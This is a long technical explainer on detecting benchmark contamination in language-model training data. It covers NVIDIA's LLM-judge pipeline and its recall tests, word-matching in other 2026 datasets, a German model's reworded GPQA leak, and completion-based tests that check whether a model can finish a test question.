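Working out that the fence costs 182 dollars requires first finding the garden's perimeter, which is 26 metres. The field problem leads to the same kind of quadratic equation, but the field measures 7 by 12 metres and has a perimeter of 38 metres, so knowing its answer doesn't give the answer for the garden.

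Method leakage covers training problems that differ from the test item "only in surface details or numeric values". The Diane problem about ages would fit this label. NVIDIA's judge for OpenMathInstruct-2 left such problems in the data, so the company has since broadened its definition of contamination.

NVIDIA deletes a sample only if the judge gives it a contaminating label and also rates its severity 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity measures how much of an unfair advantage the sample would give. The prompt explains only the ends of the scale, where 0 is harmless and 4 means the sample must be deleted. The judge therefore has to decide for itself whether the field problem is a 2, and is kept, or a 3, and is deleted. The judge also rates its confidence in the severity, but the deletion rule doesn't use that rating.

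Separating the label from the severity is still better than a plain yes or no. A developer who considers practice with new numbers legitimate could keep everything labeled "method leakage" without rerunning the judge. Readers of NVIDIA's results can't make that adjustment, because the company does not break down its removals by label.

Answer leakage is probably the hardest label to apply. The judge sees the two problem statements without their solutions and must decide whether solving one gives the answer to the other. This is easy for the garden problem, but for a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, the judge may have to solve both, and the format allows only one sentence of reasoning. Llama 3.1 405B made this kind of mistake with the cubic equation in OpenMathInstruct-2.

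### What NVIDIA removed

The pipeline removed 14,793 samples from the SFT data and 5,878 from the RL data. These samples matched questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. The other eight, mostly recent tests of agents or expert knowledge, had no matches.

MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam, accounted for 1,254 of the 1,808 matched questions, or about a tenth of the exam's questions. A quarter of MATH-500 had a match, as did about 15% of both IFBench, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks.

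Some of the MATH-500 matches were Chinese translations, and a few of these also asked for something derived from the original answer. If the answer to the test item is 3/8, for example, the altered problem might ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 11. A judge can catch such a text, which still teaches the answer but which word matching would probably miss because it shares almost no word runs with the English question.

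Other contaminated samples could have been found without a judge. Terminal-Bench instructions appeared almost word for word in RL prompts, with setup instructions added in front and different file paths. A search for shared sequences of words should find most of these, but NVIDIA does not report how many of the 20,671 samples such a search would have caught. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam appeared as copies, as paraphrases, and as steps in the solution of longer problems.

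Prompts from NVIDIA's own chat benchmark also appeared in its training prompts in seven other languages, including Polish and Japanese. One was a puzzle about travelling a short distance, with 50 metres in place of 500. NVIDIA describes the puzzle as widely shared, so it probably entered both the benchmark and the training data from the internet. Keeping the benchmark out of the training data would not have prevented this overlap, so it isn't contamination under the test that Angulo and colleagues propose. A chat prompt also has no single answer to leak, although a model could still benefit from practising on it.

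NVIDIA does not report training a model with the flagged samples left in, so the effect of the removals on scores is unknown.

### A test with altered questions

Nobody knows which samples in real data are contaminated, so NVIDIA tested the pipeline on contamination it made itself. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and altered every question in 13 ways, at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

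A verbatim copy has no strength levels, so each question should have 12 × 4 + 1 = 49 variants. That gives 4,361 contaminated texts for the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 9,702 for the 198 GPQA questions, matching the totals NVIDIA reports. Some alterations were mechanical, such as typing errors and missing words. NVIDIA used a language model other than the judge to write the paraphrases, translations and abstractions.

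The judge found 87.5% of the Terminal-Bench variants and 79.1% of the GPQA variants. NVIDIA compared the judge with word overlap and embedding similarity, setting thresholds strict enough that neither measure flagged a harmless text. Word overlap found about a quarter of the variants, and embedding similarity found about half.

NVIDIA also reports recall for each alteration, as a percentage averaged over the four strengths:

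| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Capitals and small letters swapped | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hidden among other questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Nearby words reordered | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Extra spaces | 92.7 | 93.9 |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| Typing errors | 88.5 | 84.8 |
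| Only the middle kept | 82.6 | 63.1 |
| Only the end kept | 80.9 | 71.1 |
| Abstraction | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words dropped | 67.1 | 55.3 |

These figures count a variant as found if word overlap, embedding similarity or the judge matched it to its source, but the real pipeline deletes data based only on the judge's verdict. Weighting the rows by the number of variants gives overall rates of 89.2% for Terminal-Bench and 81.6% for GPQA, about 1.7 and 2.5 percentage points higher than the judge's results alone.

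The difference could be much larger for a single alteration. If it all came from one row, the judge's own recall there would be about 20 points lower on Terminal-Bench and 30 points lower on GPQA. The row for questions hidden among others could be that row, because word overlap easily detects a buried copy, while the judge reads only 8,000 characters of each text.

The overall percentages also depend on which alterations NVIDIA chose. Only 12 of the 49 variants are paraphrases, translations or abstractions, the types that word matching handles worst. The average for those three types is close to the overall figures, though, at 88.5% on Terminal-Bench and 79.2% on GPQA.

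### Misses that are not all errors

NVIDIA counted every variant as contaminated, however little of the question remained. A crop of the garden question might leave only "What is its perimeter?", and a strong abstraction might turn it into "Find one measurement of a shape from two others". Neither text reveals the test item, so a judge is right to answer "no contamination", but NVIDIA counts that answer as a miss.

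NVIDIA says the misses were concentrated in severe crops, heavy word loss and strong abstraction, so it considers its recall figures conservative, which is reasonable for those rows. Results at each strength would have been more useful, since recall at a strength of 0.25 matters far more in practice than recall at 0.9.

The three methods together missed 20.6% of the GPQA translations (about 163 of 792). The explanation doesn't account for these misses, because a faithful translation keeps the whole question in any language. Translations at higher strengths used more distant languages. Terminal-Bench translations were easier to find, probably because commands and file names stay the same in every language.

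It is unclear whether the judge misjudged the translated questions or never received them. A small embedding model may score an English question and its translation below 0.75. The windows may add to the problem, because a Hindi letter takes three bytes. A 512-byte window holds about 170 Hindi letters, against roughly 500 English ones, so even a perfect translation would match only part of the English window. NVIDIA doesn't name the languages it used, so this is a guess.

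### One false alarm in 12,763

The judge wrongly flagged only one harmless text. The harmless texts were unaltered questions from other benchmarks, which NVIDIA chose because they are hard to tell apart from the tested ones. For Terminal-Bench, it used the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, in which a model must fix or extend real software projects, and for GPQA, 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro.

That number is the full size of MMLU-Pro, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *MMLU-Pro*. GPQA covers physics, chemistry and biology, and only 3,148 of the MMLU-Pro questions are on those subjects. The rest include 1,101 on law, 499 on philosophy and 381 on history. A judge would need little skill to tell a question about contract law from one about quantum mechanics.

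Some of the harmless texts may never have reached the judge. NVIDIA does not say whether the limits in step 3 applied in this test or how many of the texts passed them. All of the harmless texts had a word overlap below 0.5 and an embedding similarity below 0.85. If the usual limits applied, the judge read only those with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.85, which could be thousands of texts or a few dozen.

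The number of harmless texts the judge read matters because it flagged only 3% of the pairs it read in the real data. If it had read all 12,763 harmless texts, one error would be a rate of less than 0.01%, and at that rate almost all its flags in the real data would be correct. If it had read only 50, one error would be a rate of 2%, and at that rate about two-thirds of its flags in the real data would be wrong.

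The test also contained no training questions that deliberately used the same method as a test item, such as the field problem. The judge has the most discretion in these cases, because it must choose between severity 2 and severity 3. A maths collection may hold hundreds of problems about rectangles and quadratic equations, and NVIDIA's results don't show what share of them the judge would delete. As with the Diane problem, whether those deletions would be errors depends on the definition of contamination.

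Even under NVIDIA's broad definition, a better test is possible. Consider this question:

"A rectangular garden is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has a perimeter of 42 metres. What is its area?"

The wording barely differs from the test item's, but the answer is 108 and the solution needs only a linear equation. We would learn more about false positives from a few hundred questions like this, checked by people, than from 12,000 questions from another exam.

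People could also read a sample of NVIDIA's 20,671 real removals. NVIDIA describes no human check of them. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for a family of small models, which sent pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to an LLM judge and then to human inspection. Its developers counted a training sample as contamination only if it tested the same thing as the benchmark item, and did not count related examples constructed independently.

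### How retrieval limits recall

NVIDIA acknowledges that a contaminated sample outside the shortlist, or below the limits in step 3, always stays in the data. The recall of the whole pipeline is therefore a product:

recall = s × g × j

Here s is the share of contaminated samples that make the shortlist, g is the share of those shortlisted samples that pass the limits, and j is the share of the remaining samples that the judge recognizes. Even with a perfect judge (j = 1), recall cannot exceed s × g.

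*Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) shows how low s can fall when maths problems are heavily reworded. Rashid and Kellis used embedding models to match 500 competition problems with reworded versions in MathNet-Retrieve, the benchmark that Habibullah and colleagues also used. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger relative of the model NVIDIA used, placed the right text in its top ten for 95.2% of the light rewordings but only 21.0% of the heavy ones. The figures for a Google model were 97.6% and 55.4%.

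Near-misses again ranked above true equivalents. In one case, a problem with a single inequality sign reversed had a cosine similarity of 0.860 to the original, while the true equivalent, with its variables renamed, scored 0.821 and ranked fourth. Both would have passed NVIDIA's threshold of 0.75, but the true equivalent could still be left out if texts that look closer to the original fill the shortlist.

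NVIDIA's shortlist holds up to 24 samples instead of ten, which gives a reworded copy of a test item more room to appear, but they are drawn from 23 million. MathNet-Retrieve's decoys are deliberate, but generated training data such as OpenMathInstruct-2 can contain similar ones by accident. If a few dozen samples keep a test item's wording and change its numbers, they can push a reworded copy off the list.

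NVIDIA's test does not measure this loss. Each question had 49 variants, and if only 24 of them could have reached the judge, it could have found at most 49%. It found 87.5% on Terminal-Bench, so NVIDIA must have tested the variants in smaller groups or without the limit. The reported recall measures how well the pipeline recognizes altered questions among a few thousand other texts. Recall would probably be lower in a search of 23 million.

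The limit of 24 also affects ordinary copies. On average, NVIDIA removed about 11 samples for every benchmark question with a match, and popular questions presumably had many more. If the limit applied to the whole dataset and a question had 100 copies, at least 76 would have remained after one search. Repeating the search after each round of deletions until the judge flagged nothing new would remove most of the remaining copies. It would still miss a reworded copy if enough harmless look-alikes ranked above it to fill the shortlist, because the judge would leave them in the dataset.

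## Training sets checked by word matching alone, and the reworded GPQA questions of 2026

NVIDIA is still an exception in using a judge. Other developers who released large training sets in autumn 2026 instead searched them for word sequences that also appear in benchmarks. A German team's mistake that summer shows what can go wrong when a team doesn't run even that search.

### Why developers still match words

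Word matching is fast on ordinary processors. The program builds an index of the word runs in the benchmarks, then reads each training text once and looks up its runs. A judge, however, needs a shortlist, and making one usually means embedding the whole dataset first. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, accompanies a release of 21.6 terabytes of training data. Embedding all of it would take about 166 days at the speed Spiesberger's team reached with eight H100 processors.

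The job would take under three days on 512 processors, which a developer that trains a 375-billion-parameter model can afford. Cost is therefore a better excuse for skipping the job for a small team than for a large one.

A fixed rule also gives the same result every time, on any computer. A model used as a judge may give different results when run again, as Gemini 3 Flash did for Spiesberger's team. If a company retires the model, nobody can repeat the check.

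The third advantage of word matching is that people can trace each decision. A match comes with the shared words, and a person can often tell quickly whether they reveal a test question. A language model judge can give a reason for its verdict, but that reason may not be what produced it.

### Giving rare phrases more weight

The K2-Horizon developers reportedly indexed the 8-word sequences in 208 benchmarks and gave rare sequences more weight than common ones. The highest contamination rate they found was reportedly 0.026% of documents.

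Weighting reduces false alarms from stock phrases. In a common version of the method, a run g that occurs in n of N documents gets the weight

w(g) = ln(N / n)

and a document's score is the total weight of the runs it shares with a test item, divided by the total weight of all the item's runs. Suppose an item has ten runs, four of them from an instruction that appears in 10,000 of a million documents, and six that appear in only one. The common runs weigh 4.6 each and the rare ones 13.8. A document that shares only the instruction would score 40% without weights, but 18% with them.

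Giving stock phrases less weight is safer than ignoring them. Olmo 3's developers ignored them, and copies of logic puzzles got through their filter. With weighting, an exact copy still scores 100%, however common its phrases are, because it shares every run of words with the original. But weighting can't recover matches lost to rewording.

This matters for K2-Horizon because about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data are synthetic, and some of its released datasets consist partly of rewritten text. Contamination could also have affected the developers' choice of data. They chose the mix by predicting how well a full-sized model trained on it would score on benchmarks, so a source containing reworded test questions would have looked better than it was.

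A rate as low as 0.026% also doesn't rule out serious contamination. One copy of each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions would make up only 0.02% of a dataset of a million documents. The share of each benchmark found in the data would be more informative about the scores.

The release does let others run a better check, since anyone with enough computing power can search the published data with a judge.

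### Seventeen documents in 159.6 million

Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *QVAC Genesis III*, describe a collection of 191 billion tokens of science and maths text that language models wrote at Tether, the cryptocurrency company. Its purpose is to train small models that can run on phones and laptops. The team made it in three steps:

1. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, reads a passage from the web and writes a question with four answer options.
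2. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, answers the question.
3. If the answer is right, QwQ-32B explains why each option is right or wrong. If the answer is wrong or unclear, QwQ-32B explains the mistake and gives a correct solution.

Each finished text includes the whole question with its options.

The team then searched the collection with Decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that looks for runs of tokens shared with benchmark items. A document counted as contaminated if it met either of two conditions:

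- It overlapped with at least 60% of the item's answer, and the match included meaningful terms.
- It overlapped with at least 40% of the item's passage, which is the text that a reading-comprehension question is about.

Matches need to include meaningful terms because answers are often short. If the answer is "the Treaty of Westphalia in 1648", a text could match half of its six words with only "the", "of" and "in".

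Decon found 190 matches with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark based on Wikipedia, and people judged all of them to be false positives. Vitabile and colleagues do not give the cause, but a science text can easily share a definition or a list of names with an encyclopedia article. GPT-3's developers had run into a similar problem with other reading tests.

Only 17 documents remained as verified contamination. Counting the SQuAD matches, at least 190 of the 207 flags were wrong, so precision was at most 8%. Precision this low is expected when true copies are so rare, and it did no harm here because people could read every flagged text. They could not have read all of the 50,000 questions that the judge flagged in OpenMathInstruct-2.

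The team also reports that only 0.005% of the MMLU test leaked, or 3 of 56,168 items. That total is exactly four times MMLU's 14,042 test questions, so the scan probably counted each question once per answer option. The leaked share of questions would then be at most 0.02%, which is still negligible.

### What a near-zero count means for generated text

The count is good evidence that Genesis III contains very few verbatim copies. It also makes the comparison with Cosmopedia-v2, an older collection of generated text, a little more convincing. The team trained models of the same design on each collection, and those trained on Genesis III did better on science tests. Decon found 313 contaminated documents among Cosmopedia-v2's 39.1 million, so copied questions cannot explain Genesis III's advantage.

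A model that has memorized a test question can restate it in other words, and Decon would probably miss the restatement. The 17 documents contain GSM8K and MMLU questions that a model reproduced word for word, which suggests that at least one of the models had memorized them. All 17 come from the part of the collection on wrong or unclear answers. For those texts, QwQ-32B was given the small model's full response, whereas for correct answers it was given only the question, its options and the right answer. The small model may have recited the test questions in a long, unfocused response, and QwQ-32B may have copied them.

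The team searched for duplicates by comparing runs of 60 words and marked only 1,729 documents as near-duplicates. But the whole collection came from about 500,000 web passages, with more than 300 documents per passage, and the team had the explanations written in four styles, such as a textbook chapter and a dialogue. Many documents must therefore cover the same material in different words. If the search for duplicates finds so few of these restatements, a search for shared word runs is unlikely to do better with reworded test questions.

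The collection also resembles the tests by design. Its categories include "college_biology" and "high_school_biology", both MMLU subject names, and its questions have four options, as MMLU's do. Some of the improvement may come from practice with this type of question, as in Spiesberger's murder-mystery experiment.

A judge could help separate these effects. It would have to give about 70,000 verdicts to check the five nearest documents for every MMLU question, which is a small job once someone has embedded the collection.

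### Ten passes over a set of reworded tests

Soofi S is an open model for German and English, built by a consortium of German research institutes and companies. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source in the model's training data, with the number of tokens and passes for each. One source is QA-base, which the team made and published as AIML-TUDA/QA-base. It was meant to contain reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in both languages.

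Many benchmarks, such as MATH and GSM8K, have separate training questions. GPQA has only test questions, but a published version of the dataset labels them "train". The team's software chose questions by that label, so it had GPQA's test questions reworded.

The developers trained the model on QA-base for ten passes in each language during the last part of pretraining, when they concentrate on their best data. QA-base made up about 0.05% of that data, and GPQA was only a small part of QA-base.

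In July 2026, Elie Bakouch, who was not on the team, publicly reported that the model had trained for ten passes on a lightly reworded version of GPQA Diamond. One of the developers replied that the team would withdraw the GPQA results. Droste and colleagues then revised their report to describe the error, its cause and an audit of the data.

The team's openness made the discovery possible. Its report names the dataset and gives the number of passes, and anyone could compare the published questions with GPQA. If the team had released only the model, outsiders would have seen little more than a good score.

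Before the error was discovered, the team relied on the labels to keep test questions out, and its account of the original training data does not mention searching the finished mixture for benchmark items. The team has since replaced the labels with a list of the parts of each benchmark that are safe to use, based on the benchmark's original publication. It also now searches the final mixture before training for n-grams shared with any of its tests.

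### How much of the lead came from GPQA

The most useful comparison is with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture as Soofi S. The Soofi S team used this comparison to measure the effect of its choice of training data.

| Test | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Original lead | Lead in the revised report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | 9.6 | — |
| GPQA Diamond in German | 41.9 | 37.4 | 4.5 | — |
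| Average of English tests | 70.1 | 68.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Average of German tests | 79.1 | 74.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The revised averages leave out GPQA and a group of tests that the team had held out while choosing its data. In these averages, the English lead is two-thirds smaller and the German lead is slightly larger. Removing GPQA probably doesn't account for the whole change, because in a plain average of 20 tests, dropping one with a lead of 9.6 points would lower an overall lead of 1.8 points to about 1.4.

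GPQA counted for much more in the chart that opens the original report. The chart shows a "Capability Index", which divides each of five results by the best model's score on it and then averages them. GPQA Diamond was one of the five, so its 198 questions had as much weight as the average of all the English tests. If the code result is the average of HumanEval and MBPP in English, the published scores give Soofi S an index of 95.4 and Nemotron 89.6, a lead of 5.9 points before rounding. Without GPQA as a separate result, the lead is 2.5 points.

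Soofi S's 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to 19 questions. The rewordings probably explain much of it, because the two models were almost level on similar tests. Soofi S was 1.1 points ahead on the science and maths part of MMLU and 0.2 behind on MMLU-Pro. An unusual lead suggests a leak but doesn't prove one. Soofi S also led by 16.8 points on English competition maths and trailed by 2.1 on the German version, and differences in training data could produce that pattern without any leak.

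According to the original report, the science gains came mainly from the reasoning material in the last part of pretraining. The model was also trained on the GPQA rewordings in that period, so its GPQA score can't show which of the two helped. Repeating that stage without QA-base would show which one did.

Ten passes over the GPQA questions also had far less effect on Soofi S than sixteen passes over the reworded MMLU had on Llama 2 in 2023, when Llama 2 was fine-tuned on little else. Soofi S was trained on the GPQA questions among trillions of other tokens and still got more than half of the questions wrong, so a modest score doesn't show that a model was never trained on the test.

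### Whether a judge would have caught it

A language model judge would almost certainly have caught this leak. NVIDIA's combined checks found 93% of paraphrased GPQA questions. Judging five shortlisted texts from QA-base for each question would have required only 990 verdicts.

But the team didn't need a judge, because word overlap alone found about a quarter of NVIDIA's altered questions. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, and even five matches in one small dataset should make a developer look more closely. The team's new n-gram search would therefore probably catch the same mistake if it happened again.

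Word matching is less likely to catch scattered rewordings or translations. The team tests its models on German versions of benchmarks, so the search can find German copies, but two independent translations of a question may share few long runs of words. A language model judge would be more useful in such cases.

Contamination detectors cannot find test questions in data that nobody checks, and a developer who borrows a dataset may assume that its makers have already removed them. The QA-base error began inside the team, but most of the model's training data came from elsewhere. In the first stage of pretraining, Soofi S trained on German text from MultiSynt/MT, the translated corpus whose makers did not decontaminate it before release. This text made up about 1% of the planned mixture for that stage, or 234 billion tokens. Anyone who downloaded the original QA-base for another model also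 got the reworded GPQA questions, and correcting the dataset does not remove them from existing copies.

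## Asking a model to finish a test question

When a model's training data are private, outsiders can still check for contamination by giving the model part of a test item to finish. If the model reproduces text it could not have worked out, the item was very probably in its training data. The main difficulty is telling which text a model could have worked out.

### From whole datasets to single items

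In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* (2023), Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked ChatGPT to generate the first examples of well-known datasets. Their prompt gave only the dataset's name, the format and the split (training, validation or test). They called ChatGPT contaminated with a split if it produced real examples with their labels, and suspicious if it produced only characteristic details of the dataset, such as the format or the numbering. ChatGPT reproduced the beginning of CoNLL-03, a set of news sentences in which the names of people, places and organizations are labelled. It could also generate examples from the test split, and it repeated annotators' mistakes, such as labelling China as a person.

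The opening of a dataset is a poor sample, because people probably quote it more often than the rest. Sainz and colleagues found that ROOTS, the public training corpus of the BLOOM models, contained the first sentence of CoNLL-03 with its labels and nothing else from the dataset. A model trained on ROOTS could reproduce that sentence without having been trained on any test items.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, used random items and had GPT-4 judge the results. Their procedure for each split was:

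1. Pick ten items at random.
2. Give the model the name of the dataset and split, the first part of an item, and the item's label if it has one. Tell the model to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset.
3. Show GPT-4 the completion and the real ending, and ask whether they match exactly or nearly.
4. Call the split contaminated if GPT-4 finds at least one exact match or two near-exact ones.

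The judge could answer only "Yes" or "No". Its prompt included four solved examples, one of an exact match and three of near-exact matches. In one near-exact match, the real text was "Microsoft's Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB" and the completion was "Microsoft has increased the storage capacity of its Hotmail e-mail service to 250MB". The prompt had no example of a pair that should get a "No".

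The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 14 splits of seven datasets, and two experts applied the same rule by hand. The judge agreed with the experts on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 for GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 result is more informative because the experts had called half of those splits contaminated and half clean. For GPT-3.5 they found only one contaminated split, which the judge missed, so a judge that always answered "No" would also have scored 13 out of 14.

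These figures measure how well GPT-4 compares two texts, not how well the test detects contamination, because the experts judged the same completions and could not see the training data either. To check detection, Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that it had shown no sign of knowing. Afterwards it reproduced at least one item from each exactly. GPT-4 also nearly reproduced questions from the GSM8K training set, which OpenAI had said was in GPT-4's training data.

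Training on an item can make a model recite it, but a model may also produce the right ending without that training. One of the paper's own examples of an exact match illustrates this. It comes from WNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence either follows from the first or doesn't. The first describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." When given the label for "follows", GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which is the real second sentence. When given the opposite label, it wrote "The dog waited at the top."

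The paper uses this pair to argue that the prompt needs the correct label. But a model could produce both answers by replacing "it" with the right animal or the wrong one. A person who had never seen WNLI could do the same, so the exact match is little evidence of memorization.

As a control, the researchers also compared completions from prompts with and without the dataset's name, scoring them automatically. They attributed any improvement from adding the name to contamination. However, only the prompt with the name included an instruction to match the original exactly, which could itself bring the completions closer to the real text.

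### Qwen and MATH-500

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, dropped both the dataset's name and the judge. They gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a maths problem as plain text and counted how often the continuation matched the rest exactly. Their main suspects were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. These are the percentages of problems completed exactly:

| Model | Benchmark | 40% shown | 60% shown | 80% shown |
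|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 8.2 | 21.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. Nothing in the opening suggests 2²⁴ or perfect powers. Llama continued with a different question about divisors.

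Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version of Llama is a better control, because Llama 3.1 8B solved only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same set-up. The chat version solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters.

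Wu and colleagues tried to explain why reinforcement learning raised Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. They suspected that the training was bringing out answers the model had already memorised. When they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. This result fits their explanation, though arithmetic differs from competition maths in other ways too.

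The AIME 2025 rows show that a model can complete a problem exactly without having trained on it. The competition took place after all these models were released, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed five of its 30 problems when given the first 80% of the text, and Llama completed three. The models must have guessed those endings or been trained on similar problems from elsewhere.

### How much text is left

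Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often such guesses occur in seven open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 chat models, two Qwen3 models, Olmo 3, and two R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math. His benchmarks were MATH-500, an older set called MinervaMath, and the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. He used the AIME problems as true negatives, meaning items a model has not trained on, but only the 30 from 2026 are too recent for all seven models. The Qwen3 models and Olmo 3 may have trained on the 2025 problems.

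Anand compared two matching rules. Exact match requires the continuation to begin with the real ending, apart from minor differences in format. The other rule uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. He cut the continuation to the length of the real ending, so the score is the number of words in that series divided by the number in the ending. He flagged scores of 0.75 or more.

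The baker question from the first section shows how a model can trigger both rules without any memory of the text. After 60% of its 20 words, the model has seen:

"A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70"

The real ending is "rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?" Suppose a model guesses "rolls by noon. How many rolls are left?" Seven of the eight words agree, so ROUGE-L is 7/8, or 0.875, and the test flags the model even though the match isn't exact. If the prompt contains the first 80% of the text, only "many rolls are left?" remains, and a model that has read other school maths problems could easily supply those four words exactly. If the prompt contains only the first 40%, the missing part includes the number 70, which the model cannot work out.

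On the AIME problems, exact match gave no false positives when models saw 40% or 60% of the text. At 80%, it flagged 8.6% of model-problem pairs. The ROUGE-L rule flagged 2.1% at 60% and 13.1% at 80%. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m + n", which may be all that is missing at 80%.

The 8.6% is 36 flags among 420 pairs. The rate on AIME 2026 alone was 6.2% (13 of 210 pairs), so possible exposure to the 2025 problems doesn't explain the effect. Anand gives a 95% range of 6.3% to 11.6% for the pooled rate, but the true uncertainty is larger because all seven models completed the same 60 problems, and one easily guessed ending can cause flags for several models. For the same reason, the zero at 60% is less certain than it would be with 420 independent pairs, and the true rate there could be as high as about 5%.

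Short endings caused many of the flags on MATH-500 as well. These are the percentages flagged by ROUGE-L after models saw 60% of each problem:

| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| 9–14 | 162 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| 15–24 | 105 | 16.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |

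Across the seven models, between 49% and 73% of all flags came from endings of eight words or fewer. Some of these flags may be correct, since a model that has memorized a problem will also recite eight words more reliably than 25. But given the false positives on AIME, many probably came from guessing. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary prose. OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as those of passages in its training data.

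Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of a problem and withholding at least 15 words. When 60% is shown, only 160 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 are long enough, so a tester who wants a larger sample would have to show less of each problem.

He had expected stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" to explain at least 30% of the flags. He compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length and found that stock phrases explained only 21%. Most of the guessable endings seem to follow from the particular problem, as in the baker problem.

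### Comparing models with one another

If an ending is easy to predict, models from other families should predict it too. Anand therefore kept a flag only if the median ROUGE-L of models from other families on the same problem was below 0.5. At 60%, this filter reduced the share of MATH-500 flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%. The share fell from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3 and from 9.4% to 1.4% for the larger Qwen3 model.

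The remaining Qwen2.5 flags are good evidence that the model has memorized something the others haven't. But the method can also remove true positives, because MATH is an old and widely copied benchmark and several model families may have memorized the same problem. Wu and colleagues found that the base versions of Qwen3, before any training for chat, recalled many MATH-500 problems, so Qwen3 is not a clean reference.

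### Contamination without recitation

The R1-Distill results show how the test can miss contamination. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting point for the larger of these two models, exactly completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions. After DeepSeek fine-tuned it, the figure was 2.6%. Using the comparison across families, Anand found almost no recall specific to either R1-Distill model.

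Fine-tuning does not remove the benchmark from the original model's training data. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from that earlier training on the problems, even though it no longer reproduces them. Anand did not measure whether it does, and he says only that the result is consistent with a false negative.

The Qwen3 figures from Wu and colleagues show the same pattern in models of three sizes. When shown 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base models completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the problems exactly. Their chat versions, which share the same pretraining, completed 5.2%, 5.8% and 7.4%. Part of the drop may come from the test's format, because a chat model has learned to answer questions and may start solving an unfinished problem instead of continuing the text.

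Anand also tried to check the flags against real training data. He searched the corpus of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, for a 15-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 problem, and found passages from 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. Most of these copies were in specialized maths data, which Olmo 3's developers had since filtered. In a collection of general web text, he found passages from 28 problems, and Olmo 3 triggered the ROUGE-L rule on only one of them. It triggered the rule on 16 of the 163 problems that he found in neither collection. Because the search used an older corpus, it cannot establish what Olmo 3 was trained on, but the results give no sign that the flags identify the leaked problems.

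Other methods that depend on recitation have the same weakness. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested a detector that asks a model the same question repeatedly and checks whether the answers are unusually alike. Sela trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on benchmark items. In most conditions, the detector did no better than chance unless the models had memorized the text word for word. Simpler methods based on the probabilities the models assigned to the text worked better.

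### Measuring confidence with CoDeC

Zawalski and colleagues introduced CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (ICLR 2026). CoDeC measures how a model's confidence in one benchmark item changes after the model has read another item from the same benchmark, so the model doesn't have to write anything. They developed the method at NVIDIA, which used it on its Nemotron 3.5 models.

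1. Take an item x and compute the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens. A higher value means that the text surprises the model less.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same benchmark in front of x, and compute the average for x again.
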